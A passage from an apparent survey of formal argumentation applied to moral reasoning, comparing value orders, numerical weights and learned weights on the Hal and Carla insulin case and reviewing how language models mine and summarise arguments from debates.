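ASPIC+ has no separate element for the person whose interests are at stake, so a mapmaker has to name that person in the premises. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do this with the notation p_v(α), for the effect of a fact p on a value v for a person α. Breaking into Carla's house can then provide two separate reasons, one about her privacy and one about her property. The labels matter because their framework evaluates actions by the objections that individuals can raise on their own behalf.

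One recommendation is to enter ordinary facts as axioms, to keep moral disputes separate from factual ones. That would be a poor choice in the case of Hal and Carla. The neighbour's mistake about the box put Carla's spare supply in doubt, and if the claim that she had one were entered as an axiom, no argument could attack it.

Wallner and colleagues instead give each person a separate knowledge base. People start from a common pool of propositions, and each keeps only those that meet a minimum score on every value they care about. Two people can therefore build different arguments from the same pool, or reach the same conclusion through different arguments. When a person's values exclude an ordinary premise, the method deletes it from that person's knowledge base and adds its negation.

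The negation is a questionable substitute. Suppose Dan cares so much about privacy that he refuses to argue from what the neighbour saw through Carla's window. The method would give him the premise that the neighbour did not see a full box, though he may have no doubt that she did. He objects to using the fact, so his objection is closer to an undercut than to a denial.

The force of a reason can also depend on whether the person acting is the one who benefits. The philosopher Chris Tucker distinguishes two kinds of weight. Justifying weight helps make an act permissible, and requiring weight helps make its alternatives impermissible. On Tucker's account, reasons of self-interest typically have only justifying weight. The risk of severe burns can justify staying out of a burning building, but it does not oblige anyone to stay out. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*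 (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) translates the two kinds of weight into formal argumentation.

Hal's survival may work in the same way, permitting him to take the insulin without obliging him to. Argument A fits this, since it concludes only that he may take it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme has a single "should", so it can't express the view that he may take the insulin but is free not to. When both people have money and their interests count equally, they conclude that Hal is morally obliged to take it.

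### Facts that change sides

A rule such as r₁ assumes that a promise normally counts in favour of keeping it. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that any fixed rule determines which way a fact counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites his 1993 work for the argument that moral truths need not rest on principles. According to the same entry, people may sometimes decide well by acting on reasons they perceive directly, without any moral reasoning.

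Suppose Carla lent Hal a box of insulin, which is normally a reason for him to return it to her. If Hal learns that she stole it from Dan, a particularist would say that the loan no longer gives him any reason to return it to Carla. Other facts can change from reasons for an act into reasons against it. The pleasure an act would give someone usually counts in its favour, but if Carla would enjoy watching Hal suffer, her enjoyment seems to make it worse to hurt him. A map with one permanent arrow from pleasure to "permissible" would misrepresent this case.

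Defeasible rules provide a partial reply. "Carla stole the box" can undercut the rule about returning loans. "Carla takes pleasure in his suffering" can undercut the rule about pleasure, and under a further rule, that pleasure counts against the act. Exceptions can have exceptions too. If a police officer lawfully forced a thief to promise to return stolen medicine, someone might undercut r₃ in turn.

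Yet in every example someone had to notice the exception and write the rule. The formalism can only represent exceptions, not discover them, and Dancy's followers can answer that no list of exceptions would ever be complete. This is a serious problem for a machine that applies stored rules to new situations, but less so for a map of one dispute. Such a map has to contain the exceptions that people have raised about Hal and Carla. People can add others as they come up, and the map's rules don't have to hold everywhere.

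The particularist's point also applies to the strength of reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* explains that in the fixed-priority version of Horty's theory, the order among reasons does not depend on context. Undercutting can exclude a reason but cannot make a weak reason strong.

Tucker's theory goes further by allowing a fact to be a reason only relative to a particular alternative. In his example, a child is trapped in a burning building, and a passer-by can save the child and suffer severe burns, watch, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. The child's death counts against going to the café when the alternative is a rescue, but not when the alternative is watching, since the child dies either way. Yu and colleagues represent a reason as a triple (g, o₁, o₂), meaning that the fact g favours option o₁ over option o₂.

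The insulin case has the same structure. Carla's shortage counts against Hal taking her insulin and leaving money if the alternative is to take nothing. It does not count against that option if the alternative is to take the insulin and leave no money, because she is equally short either way. An ordinary arrow from "Carla will be short of insulin" to "Hal may not take it" does not show this dependence on the alternative. The triples record it, but the mapmaker then has to compare every pair of options. In one of their ways of connecting Tucker's theory to argumentation, Yu and colleagues avoid this work by assuming that each reason applies to an option in every comparison and always has the same weight. The burning building does not fit that assumption, because the risk of burns is a reason to watch rather than attempt a rescue, but not to watch rather than go to the café.

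Even a map that includes every relevant exception can contain several principles that apply to the same case and conflict. In *Weightless Reasons*, a 2023 workshop talk, the philosopher Alan Thomas asked how a machine that stores common-sense ethics as a list of hedged principles could derive an overall verdict when those principles conflict. He noted that a natural idea is to give the reasons weights, either individually or in combination.

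## Settling conflicts with value orders and numerical weights

A person can also settle a conflict between principles by ranking the values behind them, without using numerical weights. Bench-Capon built such rankings into Dung's framework, drawing on the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. Perelman held that people who oppose each other over a decision disagree about which rule applies or which ends matter, not because one of them has made an error of logic. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on its audience. A judge may find the arguments on both sides sound and still have to choose one, and a ranking of values provides the reason for that choice.

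### Values and audiences

A value-based framework adds values and audiences to Dung's arguments and attacks:

VAF = (Args, Att, V, val, P)

V is a non-empty set of values, and val is a function that gives each argument one value, which accepting the argument would promote or defend. P is the set of audiences. An audience is an ordering of the values and stands for anyone who ranks them in that way. For an audience p, an argument a defeats an argument b if

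(a, b) ∈ Att and not val(b) >ₚ val(a)

An attack fails when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments have the same value or the audience has not ranked the two values. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, one deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's rules to the rest.

In the insulin graph, A (Hal will die) and C (Carla may die) promote the value life, and B (the insulin is Carla's) promotes the value property. D (Carla has a spare supply) promotes no value. Bench-Capon gives such arguments a special value, fact, which every audience must rank highest.

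| Audience | Attack that fails | Attacks that succeed | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life over property | B on A | A on B, C on A, D on C | {A, D} |
| Property over life | A on B | B on A, C on A, D on C | {B, D} |

Dung's rules already produced these two sets but provided no basis for choosing between them. Now each audience accepts one of the sets because of how it ranks the values.

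The rule about facts prevents wishful thinking. If someone could rank life above fact and property below both, D's attack on C would fail, and C would defeat A, leaving nothing to defeat B. That person would accept {B, C, D}, and so believe both that Carla has insulin to spare and that losing some endangers her life.

### What every audience accepts

An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. In the insulin graph, D is objectively acceptable, while A and B are subjectively acceptable. No audience accepts C, so it is indefensible.

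Here the objectively acceptable argument is also the one that a sceptical reasoner accepts under Dung's rules, but an argument can meet one standard without meeting the other. Bench-Capon starts his own analysis of the case with a chain of three arguments. The first is that Hal may take the insulin to save his life. The second is the objection that this infringes Carla's property rights, and the third is the reply that her rights are intact if he compensates her. The objection and the reply are both assigned the value of property, so every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it, which is Coleman's view.

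Christie's argument that nobody should die because of poverty is based on the value of life, and it attacks the demand for compensation. Under Dung's rules, it defeats that demand. This reinstates the objection from Carla's rights, which then defeats the conclusion Christie wanted to protect, that Hal may take the insulin. In the value-based version, the objection from Carla's rights can't defeat an argument about Hal's life for people who rank life above property. For people who rank property higher, Christie's attack fails, so the demand for compensation stands and defeats the objection. Both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin, but they disagree about whether he must pay.

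"Objectively" is a strong word here, because the agreement depends on which arguments are on the map. In an earlier analysis of the same case, Bench-Capon included the objection that Hal endangers Carla, along with the principle that nobody should save himself by endangering someone else. In that graph the plain argument from necessity is indefensible, and every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. The ranking of life and property doesn't affect either result, and the two analyses differ because they include different arguments.

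An argument that everyone accepts may still not determine what anyone does. In the cycle of claims to a single dose, Hal's claim attacks Carla's, Carla's attacks Dan's, and Dan's attacks Hal's. Suppose Hal's claim has the value life, and the other two have the value property because Carla paid for the dose and Hal owes Dan one. If life ranks higher, Dan's attack on Hal's claim fails. If property ranks higher, Hal's attack on Carla's claim fails, and Carla's claim defeats Dan's, so Hal's claim stands too. Hal's claim is objectively acceptable because it is accepted under both rankings, although none of the three claims is accepted under Dung's rules.

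Yet those who rank property higher accept both Carla's claim and Hal's, and there is only one dose. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, handle this by having people act only on effective arguments, meaning accepted arguments whose own attacks all succeed. Hal's attack on Carla's claim has failed, so she gets the dose. On the paper's reading, accepting both claims means that the dose goes to the person who paid even though Hal needs it.

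The label on Dan's claim also matters. If the claim rests on keeping promises rather than property, an audience that ranks promises highest will reject Hal's claim, which is then only subjectively acceptable.

### One ranking or all of them

Working out what one audience accepts is quick if the audience ranks all the values and every cycle of attacks involves at least two of them. In each cycle, some argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The remaining attacks contain no cycles, so Dung's rules give exactly one preferred extension.

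A disputed fact violates the condition. Let G be the argument that Carla has no spare supply. D and G attack each other, and both have the value fact, so no ranking of values can decide between them. People who put life first now have two positions, {A, D} and {B, C, G}. People who put property first have {B, D} and {B, C, G}, so they accept B either way. Bench-Capon concludes that anyone who wants to persuade a determined opponent should settle the facts first, because the opponent may otherwise resolve each doubtful fact in whichever way suits her.

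Checking every audience takes much longer. With *k* values below fact there are *k*! rankings, so two values give 2 rankings, five give 120 and ten give 3,628,800. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, deciding whether at least one ranking makes an argument acceptable is NP-complete, and deciding whether every ranking does is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims that a single counterexample would refute. Bench-Capon plays down the problem, arguing that most disputes involve few values, often just two. That is plausible for one quarrel about insulin, but a map of a national debate on assisted dying could easily contain ten values, particularly if the mapmaker counts each person's life separately.

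### Actions that serve several values

The function val gives each argument only one value, which can have strange results. Suppose someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life, and someone else replies that she is in no danger if he compensates her properly. In Bench-Capon's graph, the argument for compensation has the value property, so its attack on the objection, which is about life, fails for anyone who ranks life above property. Only people who rank property above life can then accept that Hal may save his own life.

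The problem is that paying Carla protects both her property and her life. Bench-Capon and colleagues give the argument for compensation the value of Carla's life instead, which removes the oddity but leaves out her property. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes a more general method, which labels an action with every value it promotes or demotes. Each label can produce its own argument, so compensation would appear on the map twice, once for each value.

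They illustrate this with the old puzzle of a farmer who has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without leaving the chicken alone with either of the others. At one point he can make progress by taking either the seeds or the dog across. Taking the dog also promotes friendship, because he likes its company, so he chooses the dog.

Friendship is the farmer's lowest value, so it breaks the tie here but could not have outweighed progress. The rule for attacks works the same way, since it compares the values of two arguments at a time. If life ranks above property, ten arguments from property affect A no more than one does.

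### Rankings that people reach by arguing

The philosopher John Searle objected that people seldom begin with a ranking of their values, but work it out while deciding what to do. Bench-Capon and colleagues agreed and reversed the procedure, so that a person starts with the conclusions she wants to accept and finds out which rankings would allow them.

They apply this to a version of the insulin case with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Suppose Hal and Carla both have money. Hal wants to accept that he may take the insulin, and Carla wants to accept that he must compensate her. A critic objects that taking it may cost Carla money, and the reply is that Hal's life matters more than Carla's wealth. The critic then objects that compensation costs Hal money, and the reply is that Carla's life matters more than Hal's wealth. With no objections left, Hal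 and Carla have agreed on what to do after only two comparisons, and neither has had to say whose life matters more.

If Hal also wants to keep his money, he has to rank his own wealth above Carla's. The procedure allows this but requires him to state it. Whether a ranking is good or bad depends on who holds it. Putting Hal's life first, then Hal's wealth, then Carla's wealth and finally Carla's life would be selfish of Hal but self-sacrificing of Carla.

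The same paper contains an algorithm that takes a set of arguments and returns a ranking of values under which exactly those arguments are acceptable, or reports that none exists. Given {A, D}, it ranks life above property. A person could use the algorithm to rationalise a conclusion she had already reached, but she would have to apply the same ranking to the rest of the map. If she dismisses an objection because life outranks property, she can't later use an argument from property to defeat one from life.

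### Scoring arguments with DF-QuAD

A ranking of values cannot record that one threat to life is certain and another remote. A quantitative bipolar framework records such differences as numbers. It is a quadruple (Args, Att, Sup, τ) made up of arguments, attacks, supports and a function τ that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A semantics then raises or lowers each score according to the argument's supporters and attackers. Cunningham and colleagues use the DF-QuAD semantics, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016.

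DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers into one number, v⁻, and those of its supporters into another, v⁺. Two strengths v₁ and v₂ combine as

v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂

Any further strength combines with the result in the same way. A single strength stays as it is, and an argument with no attackers has v⁻ = 0. The final strength σ then depends on which side is stronger:

σ = τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺
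σ = τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁻ < v⁺

The score moves towards 0 if the attackers are stronger and towards 1 if the supporters are, covering a fraction of the distance equal to the difference in strength between the two sides.

For example, the claim "Hal may take the insulin" might have a base score of 0.5. Hal's danger supports it with a strength of 0.8, and Carla's property attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The support is stronger by 0.2, so its score rises a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, ending at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

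Now add the danger to Carla's life as another attacker, also at 0.8, and let her spare supply attack that danger. The result depends on how sure one is that she has a spare supply:

| Strength of the spare supply | Strength of Carla's danger | Attackers combined | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
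| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under Dung's rules, Carla's spare supply either defeats C or does not. With numerical weights, a half-believed report of that supply removes half the danger. This suits the neighbour's report, based on a glimpse of a box in the kitchen, much better than having to accept or reject it outright.

The calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim, so it has nowhere to start in a cycle. For parliamentary debates, Cunningham and colleagues avoid cycles by letting each argument from a speech attack or support only earlier ones. Summaries of those debates can contain cycles, so for summaries the researchers repeat the calculation until the scores nearly stop changing.

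DF-QuAD also lets weak arguments accumulate. Ten objections with a strength of 0.2 each, such as the broken window and the mud on the carpet, have a combined strength of 0.89. If the only argument on the other side is Hal's danger at 0.8, the claim falls to 0.45. A mapmaker who split one objection into several nodes could change the result without adding a new reason. Arguments at full strength don't accumulate at all, because two strengths of 1 combine to give 1. If each death in the trolley problem scores 1, five deaths count for no more than one.

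The claim's base score acts as a presumption. If the claim about Hal started at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the original supporter and attacker would raise it only to 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues start every proposal at 0.5 so that the balance of the debate decides, and they read a final strength above 0.5 as net support. They give every speech argument 0.2 because that produced reasonable results in early trials, and they report that other base scores barely changed how they interpreted the results. A uniform score does little harm when comparing a debate with its summary, since both are treated the same way. In a moral decision, it would make Hal's death count for no more than the broken window. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest basing an argument's score on how often speakers made it, but that would measure popularity rather than moral importance.

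### Weights on facts instead of principles

A person can choose the base scores, and some systems get them from a language model. Baldi and colleagues try to avoid weighing moral principles by weighting facts instead. They start from assumption-based argumentation, in which strict rules derive conclusions from assumptions, and opponents can attack only the assumptions. The ethical principles are the assumptions and have no weights of their own. An attack on a principle gets its weight from the facts used to derive the attack, and their implementation uses the lowest of those facts' weights.

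In one example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. Beneficence and the risk to her health support giving it, while respect for autonomy and her refusal support withholding it. The risk has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. The two arguments attack each other, because giving the medication violates autonomy when she refuses it and withholding it violates beneficence when she is at risk. Each attack relies on both facts, so it takes the lower of the two weights, 7.

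The user sets an inconsistency budget, which is the heaviest attack she is willing to ignore. With a budget of 0, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, a third appears that contains both principles and supports both giving and withholding the medication. This extension shows how much contradiction a person would have to tolerate to keep both principles, but the robot cannot act on it because it cannot do both. To get a recommendation, Baldi and colleagues compare the weights of the two actions. Withholding has a weight of 9 and giving has a weight of 7, so they weakly recommend withholding and let a human operator overrule this.

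That recommendation depends on a comparison that the method was supposed to avoid. The 7 measures a risk of physical harm and the 9 measures reluctance, so treating the 9 as greater is already a judgement about how autonomy compares with well-being, made through the choice of scale. The recommendation is also sensitive to the risk figure, which is assumed for the example. Earlier in the paper, a patient with the same ratings for physical and mental condition has a risk of 95%, and with that figure the robot would recommend giving the medication.

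The two positions at a budget of 0 do not depend on these numbers. For Hal and Carla, the method could record how close Hal is to death and how long Carla can manage without the dose, and show which principle each choice would violate. A user could learn a good deal from that without comparing the two scores.

### Learning weights from judged cases

Instead of choosing weights, one could infer them from cases in which people already agree on the right answer. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, work with a model in which each reason counts for or against an option and has a default weight. Other facts can change that weight. An undercutter reduces it to zero, an attenuator lowers it and an amplifier raises it, so context can make a weak reason strong. In the simplest of their four formulas, the final weight of a reason with no undercutter is

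max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators)

For each option, the model adds up the final weights of the reasons for it and subtracts the final weights of the reasons against it. The options with the highest total are permissible. If only one option has the highest total, it is required.

In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is looking on. Your promise and your own pleasure each give eating it a weight of 2, for a total of 4. Your niece's hunger counts 3 for giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against. Giving it to her therefore scores 2, and you should eat the cake. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts that reason, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which attenuates the reason against giving her the cake from 3 to 1. Eating now scores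 2 and giving scores 4, so you should give her the cake, although no default weight has changed.

Alcaraz and colleagues learn the default weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights, with every weight set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. It scores each list by the number of training cases in which the list yields the correct permissible options. The algorithm then keeps high-scoring lists, replaces others with combinations of parent lists, and introduces new weights through random changes. It runs for 100 generations.

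They tested the method on artificial cases. A program generated a large graph of considerations with known weights and drew 500 smaller cases from it, each with five options. It computed the correct answers and then hid the weights. The algorithm trained on 200 cases and predicted the answers to the other 300. Averaged over 20 runs, its accuracy was about 90% with 50 considerations and above 80% with 100. It did little harm if the algorithm assumed a different one of the four formulas from the one that had generated the cases, as it still got between 92.7% and 95.7% right with 50 considerations.

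These results show that the search works when the correct answers come from weighted reasons. No person judged any of the cases, so the test provides no evidence that human moral judgements fit the model. Someone must also specify beforehand which considerations exist and which modify which, and for a real dispute that may be the hardest part. Correct predictions also don't show that the algorithm has found the original weights. With the simplest formula, doubling every weight leaves every answer unchanged, so a weight of 3 for hunger is meaningful only relative to the other weights.

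Weights learned from real cases would reflect the views of the people who judged them. If each label were decided by majority, the weights would fit the majority's judgments and dissenting ones would be lost, much as they were from Delphi's training data. The advantage over Delphi is that critics could read the weights and object to specific ones, for example if ownership were weighted 4 and danger to life 3.

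### What an order and a number assume

Someone who ranks life above property in a value-based framework has to apply that ranking whatever the amounts involved. If a mapmaker labels an argument about a one-in-a-million risk of death with the value "life", it will withstand the objection that avoiding the risk would make Carla lose her house. Numerical weights can make a small risk count for little, but only by putting life and property on one scale, where enough damage to property can outweigh a life. People who think no amount of property could justify letting Hal die will reject any such scale.

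In some conflicts, neither option may rank above the other. Suppose someone thinks respecting the patient's refusal is neither better nor worse than improving the patient's health. If they think the two are exactly equal, a slightly more effective medicine should make them favor treatment. If they still can't choose after hearing about the better medicine, they regard the options as incomparable rather than equal.

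Single numbers cannot represent this, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger. In DF-QuAD, a supporter and an attacker that both score 0.7 leave a claim at 0.5. Raising the supporter to 0.71 moves the claim above 0.5, however little that increase should matter. In the model used by Alcaraz and colleagues, two options with equal totals are both permissible, and any addition to one, however small, makes it required.

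A partial order does better, since Bench-Capon and colleagues let an audience leave values unranked. If someone doesn't rank life against property, A and B defeat each other and she is left with {A, D} and {B, D}. Making the argument on one side slightly stronger doesn't change this. But the rule for attacks treats equal values the same as unranked ones. Someone who thinks Hal's and Carla's lives matter equally gets the same graph as someone who thinks them incomparable, even though a small extra reason should move only the first person.

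Someone who prefers numbers could use ranges instead of single scores and keep only the results that hold across those ranges, which would be a numerical counterpart to objective acceptance. If Hal's danger scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and Carla's property between 0.5 and 0.65, the claim that he may take the insulin ends up with a score above 0.5 for every combination. If her property could score as high as 0.8, some combinations would put the claim below 0.5, leaving the question open.

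## Extracting argument maps from moral and political debate

People made every map of Hal and Carla so far by hand, writing out the arguments and deciding which ones attacked which. This is impractical for a long parliamentary debate or a newspaper's letters page. Argument mining automatically extracts arguments and the links between them from text. A mined map is faithful to its source if it keeps the debate's arguments, links and balance.

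### From a passage to a graph

Suppose a friend of Hal's writes: "Of course he can take it. He'll be dead by morning otherwise. Yes, it's hers, but she has boxes of the stuff." *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) turns passages like this into graphs by giving a language model a series of small tasks. The model lists the statements that contribute to the argument and replaces the pronouns, so that "it's hers" becomes "The insulin belongs to Carla". It picks out the main conclusion, that Hal may take the insulin, and looks for statements that directly support or attack it. It then repeats the search for each statement it finds, so it can attach the reply about Carla's boxes to the ownership objection instead of to the conclusion.

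In optional steps, the model identifies whether several premises support a conclusion separately or only together, adds premises the author left out, and checks whether an attack denies a statement or undercuts an inference.

The system does not allow cycles in the finished graph, because a conclusion cannot independently support its own premise. It merges statements that form a cycle into a single node. This makes sense for one person's reasoning, but the insulin case had two tenable positions because A (Hal will die) and B (the insulin is Carla's) attacked each other. On a graph without cycles, Dung's rules give only one position, even if the source contained two.

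Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time, and two annotators rated the graphs' faithfulness at 2.92 out of 3. On student essays, its F1 score for links was only 0.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of real links found.

Strict marking explains some of this, because a statement counted only if it began and ended exactly where the human annotation did. When the researchers supplied the correct statements, the score for links rose to 22.9. But an earlier system had scored 55.7 on the same essays while finding the statements itself, so the new system also had trouble with the links. The new system did better on abstracts of medical trials, where it scored 51.5 with supplied statements. The earlier system scored 39.7 there without that help, so the comparison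 favors the new system.

The graphs also varied considerably from one run to the next. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. That could be a mistake when mapping a moral debate, since people sometimes contradict themselves and a faithful map would show the contradictions.

### Premises that nobody states

Most everyday arguments leave something out. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses the example of someone who says you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. If r stands for the forecast and u for taking the umbrella, r alone does not entail u. Adding the premise r → u, that you should take an umbrella if the forecast predicts rain, completes the argument. Nearly everyone accepts this premise, so how a system words it matters little.

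In a moral argument, the unstated premise is often the very thing that people disagree about. Hal's friend states a fact, that Hal will be dead by morning, and a conclusion about what he may do. Several principles could connect them:

- Anyone may take whatever he needs to stay alive.
- Anyone may take what he needs to stay alive if the owner can spare it.
- Anyone may take what he needs to stay alive if the owner can spare it and he pays her back.

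The objection that Hal could then take Carla's last dose and let her die counts against the first principle but not the other two. The third includes the compensation that Coleman demanded. A system that adds the first principle to the map therefore attributes to Hal's friend a position that is easier to attack than the one he may hold. If the system leaves the principle out, the map has no node for the objection to attack.

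Language models can easily produce a connecting premise, but a plausible premise is not evidence that the speaker had it in mind. To create test material, Feng and Hunter gave the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for two short chains of reasoning, one from the premise to the claim and one from the same premise to a neutral or contradictory claim.

A later paper from the same team, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), tells the model in advance whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, and asks for the missing steps. Software translates the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the steps establish the stated relation. The test for entailment is that φ entails ψ if φ and ¬ψ cannot both be true. This can expose a step that fails to connect the two statements, but it doesn't show that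 the speaker would accept the step. The method also assumes that the stated relation is correct.

The translation also treats similar statements as identical. In one example, "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" count as the same because their similarity is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.6. "Hal takes the insulin" and "Hal steals the insulin" might also pass that threshold, although people could disagree about whether taking the insulin was stealing. A safer map would mark every added premise, as Pirozelli and colleagues do with grey nodes, and let the people in the debate reject any of these premises.

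### Finding moral arguments in German texts

A moral argument can also leave its conclusion unstated. *The Moralization Corpus*, by Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), contains 11,503 short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports, letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions. The researchers found the passages by searching for words with moral associations. A passage counts as moralising if it uses a moral value to justify a demand. For example, it is moralising to complain that the mayor ignores child poverty while promoting prestige projects and that politicians should answer for it, but neutral to report that researchers have collected data on child poverty.

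In 47% of the moralising passages, the demand is implicit. For example, one passage states that women still earn less than men even though the German constitution guarantees equality. The annotators had to spell out the demand that women should receive equal pay.

Becker and colleagues tested whether five language models, each given seven different prompts, could tell moralising passages from neutral ones. The scores below are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two categories and ranges from 0 to 1.

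| Model | Minimal prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command A | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Detailed instructions helped every model, but worked examples and requests for an explanation had no consistent benefit. Models missed moralising passages mainly because they missed the demand, especially when it was implicit. Yet on 73 passages that were moralising, annotators rated the models' wording of the demands 4.27 out of 5 on average. The models could usually state the demand, so recognising that a passage made one was the harder task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

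The labels used to judge the models were themselves unstable. On a subset of 150 passages, student assistants labelled 23–24% as moralising, experts on the project averaged 38%, and the models averaged 59%. In the corpus labels, which the team had reached after several rounds of review, the figure was 49%. When three experts re-examined passages in the test set that annotators had first called neutral, they reclassified 278 as moralising, out of a final total of about 700. Anyone scoring the models before that review would have counted many of their detections of these passages as errors.

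Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that models overlook moral content. They asked five models to identify the values in tweets and Reddit comments. Depending on the model and dataset, the models missed between 54% and 90% of the posts labelled with loyalty or sanctity. A smaller model trained for the task missed far fewer. But a post counted as expressing a value if any annotator thought it did, so a model that agreed with the majority of annotators would still appear to miss many cases. Whether models appear to find too much morality or too little depends partly on how researchers combine annotators' judgments.

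### Learning arguments or learning datasets

A mining model can do well on a benchmark without having learned to recognise arguments in general. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, by Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), trained four models on each of 17 English datasets in turn and tested them on all 17. In each dataset, people had marked sentences as arguments or not. The models were BERT, two of its close relatives, and WRAP, a version with extra training in recognising arguments. The best macro F1 on a model's own dataset averaged 0.79. On other datasets, 97% of the results fell below that average and 62% fell below 0.65.

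Feger and colleagues then removed punctuation and words such as "because", "therefore" and "against", which cut each sentence by about half. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". If the models had relied on the words that connect reasons to conclusions, their scores should have fallen sharply. In transfers between datasets, the average score of the three ordinary models fell by 0.02 or less. WRAP's fell by 0.05, which suggests that its extra training had taught it something about the form of arguments.

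The ordinary models had apparently learned which topics and words often appeared in sentences labelled as arguments. Such a model could classify any sentence about euthanasia as an argument because its training data contained many arguments about euthanasia. Training on 16 datasets together and testing on the remaining one raised average scores to between 0.63 and 0.66, still well below 0.79.

Two other factors may explain part of the result. The datasets define arguments differently, so a model that has correctly learned one definition will make mistakes under another. Some arguments also lack connecting words, so a model has to recognise them from their content. Feger and colleagues assumed that such arguments were rare in their data, but they may be common in moral debate, given how many demands in the German passages were implicit. The experiment tested only the first stage of mining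 and used models much smaller than the leading language models of 2026.

### Links in European Parliament debates

Cunningham and colleagues tested language models on a later stage, deciding how two arguments are related. They used European Parliament debates from between 2006 and 2008, in which members discussed the numbered provisions of a resolution. Annotators with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither. Two annotators read each pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

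The annotators agreed on 76.6% of pairs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if two annotators each labelled 70% of pairs "neither" and split the rest equally between the other two labels, they would agree on 53.5% of pairs by chance, and agreeing on 76.6% would give a kappa of about 0.5. In the study, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. These values are typical of argument mining, but they mean experts often disagreed about what supported or attacked what.

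| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on eight other datasets | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The first three models had no examples to learn from. The Llama model, trained for the task on other material, did worse than random guessing among three labels. This fits the finding that argument mining models learn patterns specific to their training datasets, although Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the same problem.

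Sonnet matched the final labels on 74% of pairs, whereas the 76.6% figure is how often two experts agreed with each other. If the third annotator always sided with one of the first two, an average annotator matched the final label on about 88% of pairs, well above Sonnet's 74%.

### What the summaries left out

Cunningham and colleagues mined the graphs to check whether language models summarise debates faithfully. They had Sonnet and Haiku summarise the debates, then used Haiku, which was cheaper, to extract a graph from each debate and each summary. Every graph included the provisions under debate, so they could compare how each provision fared in the debate and in its summaries. As before, a DF-QuAD strength above 0.5 means net support for a provision.

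Their measures include the following:

- The pro-con ratio is the share of a provision's relevant arguments that favour it. An argument favours a provision if a path between them contains an even number of attacks, since attacking an attacker helps the provision.
- Acceptance is consistent if Dung-style rules accept the provision in both graphs or in neither.
- Balance is consistent if the provision's strength is on the same side of 0.5 in both graphs.
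- Strength is accurate if it differs by no more than 0.1 between the graphs.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pro-con ratio in the debate | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average pro-con ratio in the summary | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Provisions with consistent acceptance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Provisions with consistent balance | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
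| Provisions with accurate strength | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

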